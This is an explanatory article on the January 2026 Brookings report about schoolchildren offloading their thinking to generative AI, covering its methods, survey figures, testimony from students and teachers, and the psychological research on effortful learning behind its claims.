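# The Brookings report of January 2026 on students handing their thinking to AI

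## What the report is and how it was made

On 14 January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published *A New Direction for Students in an AI World: Prosper, Prepare, Protect*. The report is about schoolchildren and generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Its five authors concluded that the risks of using it in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. They put the effect on thinking first among those risks, warning that children often hand the software mental work they would otherwise do themselves and that this can harm their intellectual development.

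Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, the use of an outside tool to reduce the mental work a task demands. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, in a 2016 review, defined it a little more broadly, as any physical action that changes what a task requires the mind to process and so makes the task less demanding. A person who sets a phone reminder for a dentist's appointment is offloading, because they no longer have to remember it themselves. The definition doesn't imply harm, and plenty of offloading is harmless. The Brookings authors accept that the practice is old. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), an NPR story from the day of release, notes that keyboards and computers reduced the need for handwriting and calculators took over basic arithmetic. The Brookings authors think AI has "turbocharged" the habit, especially in schools where learning can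 feel like a transaction. A chatbot can work out which calculation a physics problem needs, do it and write up the answer, while a calculator only does the arithmetic.

### The task force and its premortem

Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report for the Brookings Global Task Force on AI in Education. At the time, Winthrop was director of Brookings' Center for Universal Education, which ran the project, and Karim was a student at the University of Virginia (Brookings, 2026). Brookings had launched the task force in September 2024, during the United Nations General Assembly, with members from governments, multilateral institutions, teacher organisations, philanthropy, business, and student and family groups.

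Brookings' *The world needs a ‘premortem’ on generative AI* (October 2024), a founding statement, compares AI with the smartphone, which many people welcomed into children's lives before its troubles became plain. It lists "the potential costs of ceding our intellectual labor to AI" among the major questions for the task force. Interviews began about three months later. The researchers were therefore already looking for offloading, which doesn't make the finding wrong but does make it less surprising.

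The task force called its work a premortem, a study done before a project has run its course to work out how it could fail. In the procedure described in Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success*, a team starts from a premise such as "It is 2035 and our project has failed", and its members propose causes. They discuss how each cause might arise and sort the causes into categories. Then they work backwards to the present, pick out the most critical risks and decide what to do about them now. Software and product developers commonly use the method. Its advocates at Brookings think it curbs overconfidence and helps people voice doubts they would otherwise hide from enthusiasts, because nobody can dismiss a concern as impossible once everyone has assumed the failure. They also concede that the method is weakened by how quickly AI changes, by people's tendency to imagine that future problems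 will resemble past ones, and by the possibility that those who hear the warnings will do nothing.

Another limit is that a premortem starts by assuming failure, so it produces a list of ways to fail without measuring how likely each one is or how often things go well. It is good evidence of what informed people fear but much weaker evidence of what is happening to children, so the report depends a good deal on the other evidence its authors gathered.

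### Interviews, panels and literature

Burns, Winthrop and colleagues limited the study to generative AI and people under 18, according to their slides, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*. They asked what risks the technology poses to students, how to reduce those risks and how to make use of the benefits. The premortem exercises began in December 2024, and the team held interviews, focus groups and consultations from January to September 2025. (The task force's web page lists this stage as running into October.) Expert panels met from June to August, and a steering committee commented on a draft in September.

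The panels used the Delphi method. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part I* describes it as a structured technique in which experts give their opinions anonymously over several surveys, and the organisers use the results to form a consensus. That consensus is still expert opinion, but anonymity keeps a senior or forceful panellist from swaying the rest.

In all, Brookings reports 505 participants from 50 countries and a review of more than 400 articles and studies. The slides break the work down by method:

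| Method | Number of people | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 226 | students, parents and educators |
| Focus groups | 71 | experts |
| Consultations | 232 | stakeholders |
| Delphi panels | 21 | education leaders and AI specialists |

These add up to 550, which is 45 more than the published total, with no explanation in the slides. A chart of the risks that participants named breaks the interviews down into 117 teachers, 68 students and 41 parents, or 226 in all. Adults outnumber students by more than two to one in the interviews, and 68 students is a small group to represent children in 50 countries. The interviews can show what kinds of experience people report, but not how common those experiences are.

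The report also starts from three premises, which Brookings lists in a Chinese-language summary, *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026). The first is that children's cognitive, social and emotional capacities develop together, so harm to one affects the others. The second is that schools look after children and prepare them for work and civic life, as well as teaching academic subjects. The third is that introducing new technology does not by itself improve education. To support the third premise, the summary cites a study by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper of 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries, which linked the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018 to significant falls in mathematics, reading and science scores. That finding is a reason for caution about technology in general, but it concerns mobile internet and does not establish how chatbots affect students' reasoning.

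### The headline conclusion

The main conclusion of Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world*, as given on the report's web page, is that at this point "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits". This judgment is about AI as children and schools use it now, and the report holds that better design and better teaching could reverse it.

Burns and colleagues name six risks: harm to cognitive development, harm to social and emotional development, loss of trust, threats to safety, dependence on AI, and deeper inequality. Under the first, they list offloading, disengagement, and declines in content knowledge, reading and writing, "durable" skills, and critical thinking and creativity. This list mixes a behaviour with its supposed results. Offloading is something students do, so a survey can record it fairly directly, but it is much harder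 to establish whether it leads to weaker knowledge and reasoning.

The report also lists six benefits: access to education, time saved for teachers, better learning outcomes, teaching fitted to the individual student, accessibility for students with disabilities, and better assessment. The authors argue that the risks differ in kind from the benefits because they undermine children's "foundational development", which children need in order to gain anything from the benefits. Brookings' Chinese summary uses trust as an example. If AI erodes trust between teachers and students, good AI teaching materials can't deliver their full value, because students learn from them within that relationship.

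*AI's future for students is in our hands*, a companion Brookings commentary, applies the same reasoning to thinking, roughly as follows. AI tools sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so users have to check the output, which takes background knowledge. Students who have let the tool do the work that would have built that knowledge are more likely to accept a falsehood as fact. They are also less able to use the tool well for anything else, so the loss extends well beyond the assignment.

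This is a reasonable argument if its premise is true, since hours saved on lesson planning would not make up for students becoming less able to learn. Establishing the premise requires evidence that children who use AI end up able to do less on their own, and that the loss lasts, but the report acknowledges that rigorous long-term studies are scarce. The report attributes the benefits to narrow use, meaning AI used for a set teaching purpose with checked content and a teacher's guidance. It attributes the risks to wide use, meaning a child's unsupervised use of general-purpose chatbots and AI companions. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends partly on which kind of use is more common.

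### How many children use AI

For the international picture, Burns and colleagues compiled surveys from seven countries and territories:

| Place | Ages | Finding | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 9–17 | 58% have used ChatGPT | 2024 |
| Australia | 14–17 | 94% have used a generative AI tool | 2025 |
| Singapore | 13–17 | 80% use generative AI at least weekly | 2024 |
| South Korea | 13–19 | 95% have used ChatGPT | 2024 |
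| Taiwan | junior and senior high school | 58% use AI at least weekly | 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 13–18 | 67% have used generative AI | 2025 |
| United States | 13–17 | 91% have used generative AI in their personal life | 2025 |

The rows can't be ranked because some surveys asked about ChatGPT alone and others about any generative AI, and because a teenager who tried a chatbot once counts as a user in Australia but not in Singapore. Still, more than half of the young people surveyed in every place listed had used AI, and in Singapore and Taiwan more than half used it every week.

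For *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Sixty-four percent said they used chatbots, well below the 91% in the Brookings table, which covers generative AI of every kind. Fifty-four percent had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, including 10% who used one for all or most of their schoolwork, 21% for some and 23% for a little. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) compares the 54% with Pew's 2024 finding that 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Use has clearly grown, though part of the increase comes from Pew counting all chatbots instead of only ChatGPT.

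Younger children use AI too. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children and media, reports on a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Eighty-six percent had used AI in some form, including the automatic summaries at the top of search results, which a child may read without choosing to, and 24% used AI daily. For chatbots alone, the figure was 67% overall and 58% among those aged 9 to 12. A later survey by the same organisation, reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found a lower figure for that youngest group, with nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of 9-year-olds having used one. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. By that age, nearly three quarters have used one, according to Chatterjee's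 *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

A student can use a chatbot to check finished work as easily as to avoid doing it, so counting users doesn't show how many hand their thinking to AI. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) comes closest of any survey to separating the two uses. University of Chicago researchers questioned 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for it in April and May 2026. Seventy percent used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63% got answers from it in at least one of three ways: 35% took an answer and improved it from what they knew, 31% rewrote it to sound like themselves, and 25% used it unchanged. That last group is roughly one in six of all American teenagers. But 77% of the users also took help that stopped short of an answer, such as ideas for starting an assignment or comments on a draft, so many students do both. When stuck,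 10% of all the teenagers turned to an AI tool first, while 65% tried to solve the problem themselves or asked another person.

Students also report mixed effects. In the same survey, 66% of those who used AI for schoolwork agreed that it helped them understand the work, and 38% agreed that they came up with fewer ideas of their own because AI was available. In the March survey, Common Sense Media found that 16% of children who used AI for homework had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, rising to 28% among those who used it for homework every day. The higher rate among daily users may mean that they are becoming dependent on AI. But some of them probably struggled with homework before they had a chatbot, since children who find it hard to stay focused on assignments were more likely than others to use AI for schoolwork every week (56% versus 45%).

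The evidence on supervision fits the report's account better. "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are," one member of the steering committee told Brookings. Common Sense Media found that among American teenagers who used AI for schoolwork in spring 2026, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% used AI tutors built for teaching. Forty-four percent had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to their own phone or laptop.

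## What students, teachers and parents told the researchers

Research on AI in schools is still young, so Brookings focused its study on the experiences of children and the adults around them. The public mostly sees this testimony in short extracts that the authors put on their slides or journalists took from the report. The extracts identify speakers only as a student, teacher, parent or expert, usually without an age, country or school subject.

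### Students

One student said of using AI, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain." Burns and colleagues put the remark on their slide about cognitive development, and GBH and the Fortune article *Students can’t reason* (Roytburg, 2026) both repeated it. Repetition can make one student's remark look like a common view. The student was also explaining why AI is tempting, and did not say that they now think less well.

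Rebecca Winthrop described more of the student interviews after the report came out. In Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, she said a number of students had told the team that they had AI write their essays, ran the text through a "humanizer" (software that disguises AI writing) and handed it in without getting caught. In AI for Education's 2026 webinar *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*, she said a high school student whose school had banned ChatGPT told the researchers that the ban didn't matter much, because students photographed their homework and gave it to the chatbots inside social media apps.

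Students used AI in different ways. Winthrop said in the podcast that motivated students kept it for busywork on material they already knew. Others had started to worry because they could no longer begin any homework on their own. That complaint is more informative than the famous quotation because it describes a specific thing that a student used to do and now finds hard. Winthrop also spoke to a first-year student at an Ivy League university who was proud of earning a C honestly while her classmates used AI and got A's. She wasn't sure how long she could keep this up, because she needed good grades for graduate school. She is outside the report's focus on under-18s, but her account shows that even someone who wants to learn can feel pressure to offload their thinking to AI.

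Some of the comments were favourable. One student told the researchers that AI lets students who lack access to knowledge "catch up just like learners in other countries". The slides also attribute the remark "AI explains things better" to a parent, a student and a teacher.

### Teachers, parents and experts

Teachers made the bluntest statements about thinking. One said, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems," and Fortune used the first sentence in its headline. Another said, "We are not using our brains to think," and added, "We are completely addicted." This teacher's "we" could include teachers or adults in general, so the remarks are weak evidence about children in particular, though people often read them as describing students. "Addicted" is probably an everyday exaggeration rather than a diagnosis.

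Teachers worried that students would come to rely on AI for writing and skip "forming logical arguments and understanding subject matter", according to a passage that a high school English teacher quotes in Mutantfrog's blog post *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*. They worried about students who enjoy writing as well as novices and those who dislike it.

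Teachers also told the researchers that AI could help students write, provided it supported the student's own effort. Their examples, according to GBH, included help with writer's block, organisation and grammar. AI can also adjust the difficulty of a reading passage for students learning a second language, and it offers some privacy to those who struggle in large groups. One teacher said that neurodivergent pupils who have trouble with structure found AI very helpful for planning their work. These reports don't contradict the complaints, because in these cases the student still does most of the thinking.

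Hostility to the technology probably doesn't explain the complaints either. *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (2026), a post by high school teacher Stephen Fitzpatrick on his blog, fitzyhistory, describes an internal Brookings survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India. Only 3% of them did not use AI. These teachers may differ from those interviewed, but the survey suggests that many teachers who worry about students' use of AI use it themselves.

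Less testimony from parents was published. The parent quoted in the slides feared that a son "might trust an AI platform more than me" with personal doubts, a worry more about family relationships than reasoning. Parents and teachers both told the researchers that students used AI for "everything", including entertainment, relationships and life decisions. Parents are well placed to notice such wide use because much of it happens at home, but they see less of how a child reasons in class.

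One expert called AI the "fast food of education". Another recalled that teenagers used to say they didn't like to read, but now say, "I can't read, it's too long." The report relates this change to "cognitive patience", the ability to stay focused on complex ideas, which may weaken if AI summarises every long text. But the comparison relies on an adult's memory of what teenagers say, and phones and short videos were distracting teenagers from books well before they had chatbots.

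### Work that students cannot recall

Teachers also described students who could not recall the information in work they had handed in. Roytburg quotes the term "digitally induced amnesia" for this and attributes it to the students never having committed the information to memory. The term is slightly misleading, because amnesia usually means losing a memory one already had.

A student writing an essay about the causes of a war has to decide which causes matter, put them in order and explain them, and will probably remember some of it afterwards. If the student pastes the question into a chatbot instead, they might read the answer once, or not at all.

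People outside the Brookings study have reported something similar. A teacher told WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, that when students who rely on AI in other classes have to discuss things in groups, it is easy to tell that "they don't know what they're saying or what they're typing". Times Higher Education cites a report by WonkHE, a British higher education publisher, in which 38% of students admitted that they sometimes submit work they can't fully explain because they used generative AI, and 47% worried that their grades don't fully reflect what they know. The students' admissions fit what the teachers noticed, although being unable to explain work isn't quite the same as forgetting it.

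The observation is believable because a teacher can check it by asking a student about the essay. It is less certain that AI is the cause, since a student who copied from a classmate or a website would also struggle to answer. Forgetting is also an old problem in schools. One secondary school student described schooling to the researchers as "memorize, recite, forget", year after year. AI may make this worse by letting students skip the memorising as well. Researchers have also tested recall in experiments, which can compare people who used AI with people who didn't.

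### Passenger mode

The other pattern is passenger mode, in which a student attends school but does only the bare minimum and has "effectively dropped out of learning", a phrase Roytburg quotes. According to the newsletter of ClassCloud, an AI company that serves schools, teachers said students were "dissociating" from their work and did not take notes, do the reading or listen in class.

Winthrop had the term "passenger mode" before the interviews began. She explained in the AI for Education webinar that it is one of four modes of engagement she and Jenny Anderson identified for their book *The Disengaged Teen*, and that ChatGPT came out when they were halfway through writing it. So the researchers applied an existing category to the testimony, and disengaged students were common enough to need a name before chatbots could have had much effect on them.

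The interviews suggest a reason why AI might produce more passengers. Winthrop said that many of the students she met on school visits and in focus groups asked why they were at school at all if technology could do everything they did there. A few responded by using AI to explore and move ahead faster, but she worried that many others would become passengers. Roytburg goes further, writing that researchers say many students already are, but neither account gives a number.

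Disengagement could also lead to heavy AI use, because students who already find school pointless have more reason to let a chatbot do their homework. A teacher would then see the two together even if AI had caused none of the disengagement. Both effects could occur in the same student, but researchers would have to follow students from before they started using AI to find out how much each matters.

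### How many named harm to thinking

A chart in the report shows which risks each group of participants identified, including harm to cognitive development, the risk relevant here. The group sizes come from slides by Burns and colleagues, and the percentages come from fitzyhistory. The last two columns of the table show how many people each percentage would represent if it were a share of participants, and the margin of error if each group were a random sample.

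| Group | Size | Share naming harm to thinking | Number of people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 65% | 44 | ±11 points |
| Parents | 41 | 46% | 19 | ±15 points |
| Teachers | 117 | 44% | 51 or 52 | ±9 points |
| Experts | 72 | 18% | 13 | ±9 points |

Most commentators assume that the percentages count people. Times Higher Education writes that 65% of the students questioned worried about their cognitive development and 14% about dependence. Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education* (2026) says that 16% of teachers called the erosion of trust "a significant concern". Fitzpatrick goes further and assumes that the chart shows the risk each person considered primary. But he gives one of the report's figures on teachers' own use of AI as a share of "teacher responses", and one teacher can give several responses. The chart may likewise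 count remarks that researchers sorted by topic.

The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that the chart's percentages are shares of people. Fitzpatrick reports that 3% of parents named safety, but one of 41 parents would be 2.4% and two would be 4.9%. He gives 27% for experts who named safety, but 19 of 72 would be 26% and 20 would be 28%. He gives 14% for students who named dependence, but nine of 68 would be 13% and ten would be 15%. If these figures are accurate, the percentages can't be shares of the groups as listed. They could be shares of a larger number of remarks, or one or two people in each of these three groups may not have answered.

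If the chart counts remarks, 65% means that about two thirds of what students said about risks concerned thinking, and a few talkative students could have contributed much of that. The experts' 18% would also be less surprising, because they may have been just as worried about thinking as the teachers were but had more to say about other risks. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part III* describes harm to thinking as the most frequent concern in the study, but experts mentioned safety more often.

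Another claim is that 56% of responses named harms and 44% named benefits. Neither Brookings' summary nor the report's web page contains these figures, so neither can clarify what the chart counts.

If the percentages do count people, 44 of the 68 students named harm to thinking. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 68), or about 11 percentage points, so the true share among all students could plausibly be from 54% to 76%. The 19-point gap between students and parents would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. The 21-point gap between students and teachers would have a margin of about 14 points, so it would be harder to attribute to chance.

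Those calculations understate the uncertainty because the 68 students were not a random sample, which requires drawing names by chance from a defined population, such as all secondary students in one country. There is no such list of the world's students, and the researchers spoke to people they could reach who were willing to talk. Students with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing than others, and students from the same school or focus group may have influenced one another. The margin of error doesn't account for either problem because it covers only the chance variation in random sampling.

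The premortem also asked people what could go wrong, and a student who thought AI was mostly helpful could still name a risk. The 65% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of students believe AI is harming them. Common Sense Media's survey is a better guide to how many students notice an effect on themselves. In that survey, 38% of those using AI for schoolwork said they had fewer ideas of their own because of it.

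People may be concerned about a risk without naming it. In the interviews, only 16% of teachers named the loss of trust, yet Winthrop says that half of American teachers don't trust that the work their students hand in is their own.

### Whether teachers can tell that AI is the cause

Teachers who say that students can't reason are usually comparing them with earlier classes. But students in 2025 had spent more of their childhood with smartphones than those in 2019, and many had lost months of school to the pandemic. Teachers can notice that work has become weaker, but they can't tell how much of the change is due to AI because they have no otherwise identical class without chatbots for comparison.

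Some teachers have no earlier classes to compare with either. The teacher who wrote the Mutantfrog post started about three weeks before ChatGPT launched. He or she has seen a growing share of students hand in AI-generated work, and says breaking some tenth graders of the habit was painful and involved several failed assignments. These are useful observations of what students do, but someone who has taught almost entirely since ChatGPT came out can't know from experience how the same students would have reasoned without it.

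AI also makes homework a worse guide to ability. An essay written with a chatbot may be better than anything the student could have written alone, so a teacher who marks only homework could miss a decline. Teachers learn more from class discussion and supervised writing, which is one reason to take the accounts of students struggling in class seriously. The Mutantfrog author now has students write every essay in class, on paper, from prompts they haven't seen before.

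Teachers in different places describe similar problems. This is good evidence that students are handing over work, since teachers can observe that fairly directly, but much weaker evidence that AI has damaged students' reasoning. The National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), which summarises a review by the education professor William Penuel, criticises the Brookings report for not systematically weighing its evidence by quality or type. The report can therefore cite a teacher's impression and a controlled trial together in support of the same risk, although only the trial can separate the effects of AI from other causes.

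### Whether students can judge their own learning

Fitzpatrick thinks the 65% figure for students is the most interesting finding in the study. He argues that students know they are taking shortcuts and that the shortcuts have drawbacks. He writes that "students are the experts" on what AI does to learning, and their answers suggest that the problem is bigger than adults realise. In his view, schools are largely at fault because they keep setting tasks that students would rather offload and give them no compelling reason to do the work themselves.

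One reader objected, in the comments on fitzyhistory, that a 12-year-old is not an expert on what AI does to learning. The reader compared students to children thrown into a pool with a life preserver before they have learned to swim, and pointed out that there is no valid long-term research on how AI affects young people's learning. Fitzpatrick replied, "Point taken," and said he had been extrapolating from the report, though the finding matched his conversations with his own high school students. Another commenter argued that students often overestimate what they know, and that part of the purpose of education is to help people understand how much they don't know.

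Students can answer some questions about their AI use better than others. They know better than anyone whether they wrote an essay themselves, and a student who can no longer start homework without AI has noticed a real difficulty. Such admissions are fairly credible because they are unflattering. But students can't know whether AI has weakened their reasoning, because they can't observe how well they would reason if they had never used it. Some may also be repeating warnings from teachers and parents.

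Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology that students worried most about getting "dumber". She added that a recent survey by Comic Relief, a British charity, also found that young adults worried more about losing the ability to think well than about losing jobs to AI. This supports Fitzpatrick's claim that young people are aware of the risk, but it doesn't show that their fear is justified.

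Knowing the risk may not protect students from it. A college teacher commenting on Fitzpatrick's essay said that students at the college share the worry behind the 65% figure and know that AI is bad for them, "but they struggle not to use it".

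## How offloading is said to harm a child's thinking

The Brookings report describes a "positive feedback loop" that keeps students using AI even when they suspect it is bad for them. "Positive" here means only that the cycle strengthens itself, so "dependence loop" is a clearer name. Rebecca Winthrop quotes the passage in Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary published four months after the report, in which she also revised her description of the harm.

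### The dependence loop

The loop begins when a student gives schoolwork to a chatbot. The work gets a good grade and takes less time and effort, so the student uses the chatbot for more assignments and for more of each one. The student then does less thinking, and the report calls the result "cognitive decline".

The report attributes this sequence to the people interviewed, who saw it as "a straightforward progression". It is a theory based on their testimony, and the passage gives no measurement of any step. Press coverage was less cautious. Roytburg wrote that the loop leads to "a measurable decline in critical thinking skills", and GBH called it a "doom loop" ending in the kind of decline people associate with ageing.

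Grades and free time are rewards, which would explain why use grows, but the passage doesn't explain how weaker thinking would lead to still more use. ProFuturo's *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation*, a summary of the report by a Spanish education programme, explains that students who exercise an ability less become more inclined to delegate it. Without this effect, heavy use might be only a habit, like that of someone who takes the lift every day but can still climb the stairs. If that person's legs weaken, the stairs become harder and the lift more tempting. The students who told the researchers that they could no longer begin homework on their own seem to be in this second position.

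In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, the Australian researchers Lodge and Loble (2026) describe a similar cycle with an extra step. A chatbot's text is so fluent that students who read it feel they have understood the subject. They then stop planning and checking their own work, hand over more of it, and end up knowing too little to judge the chatbot's output. This would explain why a student might not notice the cycle until an exam.

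Research on navigation apps provides some evidence that such loops occur. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, cite a review by Miola and colleagues, which found that people who rely more on GPS tend to know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. Miola and colleagues think poor navigators use GPS more and lose further skill as a result, but the association doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

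### Four causes

The report gives four reasons why students enter the loop, and the first is that AI is easy. Roytburg points out that cheating used to take some work, because a student had to find an answer key or persuade an older sibling to help. Pasting a question into a chatbot takes seconds. Lodge and Loble cite research showing that people generally find mental effort unpleasant and weigh, often without realising it, whether a task is worth doing in their own heads.

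AI also brings better grades. According to Roytburg, the report holds that the technology "demonstrably" improves students' work, which puts pressure on high achievers as well as strugglers. The improvement may depend on how students use AI. Lodge and Loble describe a study by Yang and colleagues of 1,445 AI-assisted writing sessions, in which the writing improved when learners reworked the AI's text and got worse when they accepted it passively. If teachers notice the difference, the students who do the least thinking would still save time but might not get better grades.

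The third cause is a human tendency to take shortcuts. The authors write that people evolved to offload and that "students naturally take shortcuts when given the opportunity", a line quoted by fitzyhistory. The evolutionary claim is hard to test, and it applies equally to adults and children, so it can't explain why children would suffer more.

The fourth cause is schooling, because schools give credit for finished tasks. One teacher quoted by Piedmont Exedra asked why students would learn if they can get credit for something "produced outside of them". The report attributes many of the harms to schools adding AI to a way of working that has hardly changed since the late nineteenth century. Of the four causes, schools have the most control over this one. For example, a teacher who grades only essays written in class gives no credit for work a chatbot does at home.

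### A 13-year-old's history essay

Suppose a teacher asks a class of 13-year-olds why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. A student working alone might go through the steps below.

| Step | What the student does | What it trains | What is lost if a chatbot does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads a textbook chapter and some of Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography | Following a long text and drawing inferences from it | Background knowledge, and practice at staying with a hard text |
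| Choosing a claim | Decides that public campaigning mattered most | Thinking of several answers and judging between them | The experience of rejecting a weaker answer |
| Finding evidence | Picks the petitions that campaigners sent to Parliament in 1792 | Recalling facts and judging whether they are relevant | Practice at telling strong evidence from weak |
| Drafting | Tries to connect the petitions to the 1807 law and notices a gap of 15 years | Putting ideas in order and finding holes in an argument | The discovery of the gap |
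| Revising | Adds the war with France as a reason for the delay and narrows the claim | Judging one's own work and changing one's mind | Practice at correcting one's own reasoning |

Kelly and Burkell emphasize the writing itself most. Once a thought is on paper, the writer can reread it, move it, compare it with another or delete it, which is hard to do in one's head. The student in the example found the 15-year gap only by trying to write a paragraph that ignored it. A chatbot's essay would probably mention the war with France from the start, so the student would never learn there had been a problem to solve.

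Kelly and Burkell doubt that it helps much if students supply the ideas, let the chatbot write the draft and then edit the style. Those students may feel that the essay is theirs, but they have skipped the drafting, which is when their ideas would have changed. They are left to write a prompt, check for invented references and perhaps disguise the text.

Lodge and Loble also use a history essay as an example, and they think a student can safely hand over part of it. They draw on cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory, the part of the mind that handles new information, can hold perhaps four new items at once. A student who is worrying about commas has less room for weighing evidence, so letting AI check the grammar may improve the thinking. The theory calls the grammar an extraneous load because it isn't part of what the student is supposed to learn. Weighing the evidence is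 intrinsic, and a student who hands that over has little left to learn from.

The two pairs of researchers disagree about brainstorming. Lodge and Loble would let a student ask AI for counter-arguments to a thesis, while Kelly and Burkell argue that students learn to think creatively by coming up with ideas. Who is right probably depends on the lesson. Grammar, for example, is extraneous to a history essay but is the point of a grammar exercise. For a 13-year-old who is just learning to argue, thinking of objections seems much closer to the point of the essay than punctuation does, so Kelly and Burkell have the better case.

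### Why the report treats children differently from professionals

A historian who asked a chatbot to summarise the same debate about 1807 would notice at once if it left out the war, having written many such summaries. In a passage quoted by fitzyhistory, the Brookings report says that professionals use AI on work "they often already know how to do" after years of practice, but that students "are not mini-professionals". Piedmont Exedra similarly reports that AI can be a "cognitive partner" to an adult, but for most young people it is a surrogate that does the thinking for them.

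The report gives two reasons for the contrast. Students lack skill and knowledge, and their brains are still developing. The report says this development, in which connections are pruned and strengthened, depends on repeated mental effort. Both reasons apply to most children, but they don't always go together. A 40-year-old learning Spanish is a beginner with a mature brain, and a 15-year-old who has programmed for years is fairly expert with an immature one. The adult should be more careful with AI than the teenager if skill matters more, and less careful if brain development does.

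Lodge and Loble's argument depends only on the first reason. Experts have a large store of organised knowledge in long-term memory, which lets them see how a problem works, while beginners get distracted by its surface. An adult beginner would have the same difficulty. Kelly and Burkell cite concerns that even professionals may lose skills they already have if they rely on AI.

### The calculator objection

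Some of AI's defenders think worries about it are no better founded than past worries about earlier tools. Roy Lee runs Cluely, an AI start-up, and Columbia University suspended him after he built a tool to help software engineers cheat in job interviews. Roytburg quotes Cluely's manifesto, in which the company admits that its product is cheating and adds, "so was the calculator. So was spell-check. So was Google." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words".

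History gives this objection some support. Kelly and Burkell describe a mid-1970s survey by *Mathematics Teacher* magazine in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, who are about 12 years old. Critics feared that the calculator would become a "crutch" and that children would forget how to do arithmetic, but Kelly and Burkell note a lack of empirical evidence that this happened. Teachers' confidence about a similar danger 50 years ago therefore wasn't good evidence that they were right.

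The Brookings authors reply that AI can do far more than a calculator. They write that language models reach into "domains previously requiring uniquely human cognitive processes". Kelly and Burkell make this argument more fully using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from recalling facts up to analysing, evaluating and creating. Arithmetic is near the bottom, so a student who uses a calculator gives up some practice in a basic skill and gains time for harder problems. A chatbot can also do the analysing and creating that the calculator was supposed to leave time for.

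Schools usually teach children to add and multiply before allowing them calculators, but a child can now use a chatbot before ever writing an essay. Kelly and Burkell think navigation systems are a closer comparison than calculators, because a navigation system takes over almost the whole task and a new driver may never learn to find the way without one.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI is just another calculator, because it shows that students can hand more kinds of thinking to AI than to a calculator. But it doesn't show that doing so harms them. That would require evidence that people build an ability by making the effort themselves.

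### What research on effortful practice supports

Psychologists studied effort in learning long before chatbots existed. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, describe "desirable difficulties", which slow people down while they practise but help them remember and use the material later. They distinguish performance, which a teacher can see during practice, from learning, a lasting change that the teacher has to infer. An essay written by AI is an extreme case, since the performance may be excellent even when the student has learned nothing.

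In one experiment they describe, by Rohrer and Taylor, participants learned formulas for the volumes of different solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, while others practised a mix. A week later, those who had practised a mix solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for the others. Mixed practice may work because it makes people keep recalling which method to use.

Learners often fail to notice such benefits. Kornell and Bjork showed participants six paintings by each of 12 artists, with some artists' work grouped together and the rest mixed, then asked them to identify the artists of new paintings. Participants did better with the artists whose work had been mixed, but most believed that grouping had helped them more. This supports Lodge and Loble's suggestion that an easy way of working can seem effective for learning.

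The finding closest to chatbot use is the generation effect. People remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone shows it to them. Bjork and Bjork explain this by distinguishing a memory's storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. The easier something is to retrieve, the less storage strength a person gains from going over it again. A student reading a chatbot's answer doesn't have to retrieve anything, so they should gain little storage strength from it.

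This research makes the report's mechanism plausible, but the experiments were much narrower than the report's claim. They compared ways of practising a formula, a movement or a painter's style, usually with a test some days later. None involved AI or tracked anyone's general reasoning over years.

Bjork and Bjork (2020) stress in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* that difficulty helps only learners who already know enough to overcome it. A 13-year-old who doesn't understand what a historical claim is will learn little from an hour in front of a blank page, and a hint from a chatbot might enable them to write the rest of the essay. The theory is therefore an argument against giving students answers they could have worked out, but it is compatible with other kinds of help.

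There is less evidence on children than on adults. In one study, 8- and 12-year-olds threw beanbags at a target they couldn't see, and those who had practised at varied distances later did better than those who had practised only at the distance in the test. Rohrer has found that spacing practice out helps in school mathematics. But in their 2020 article, Bjork and Bjork agree with other researchers that there has been little work on spaced practice and children's classroom learning, and that the right difficulty may vary a lot from child to child.

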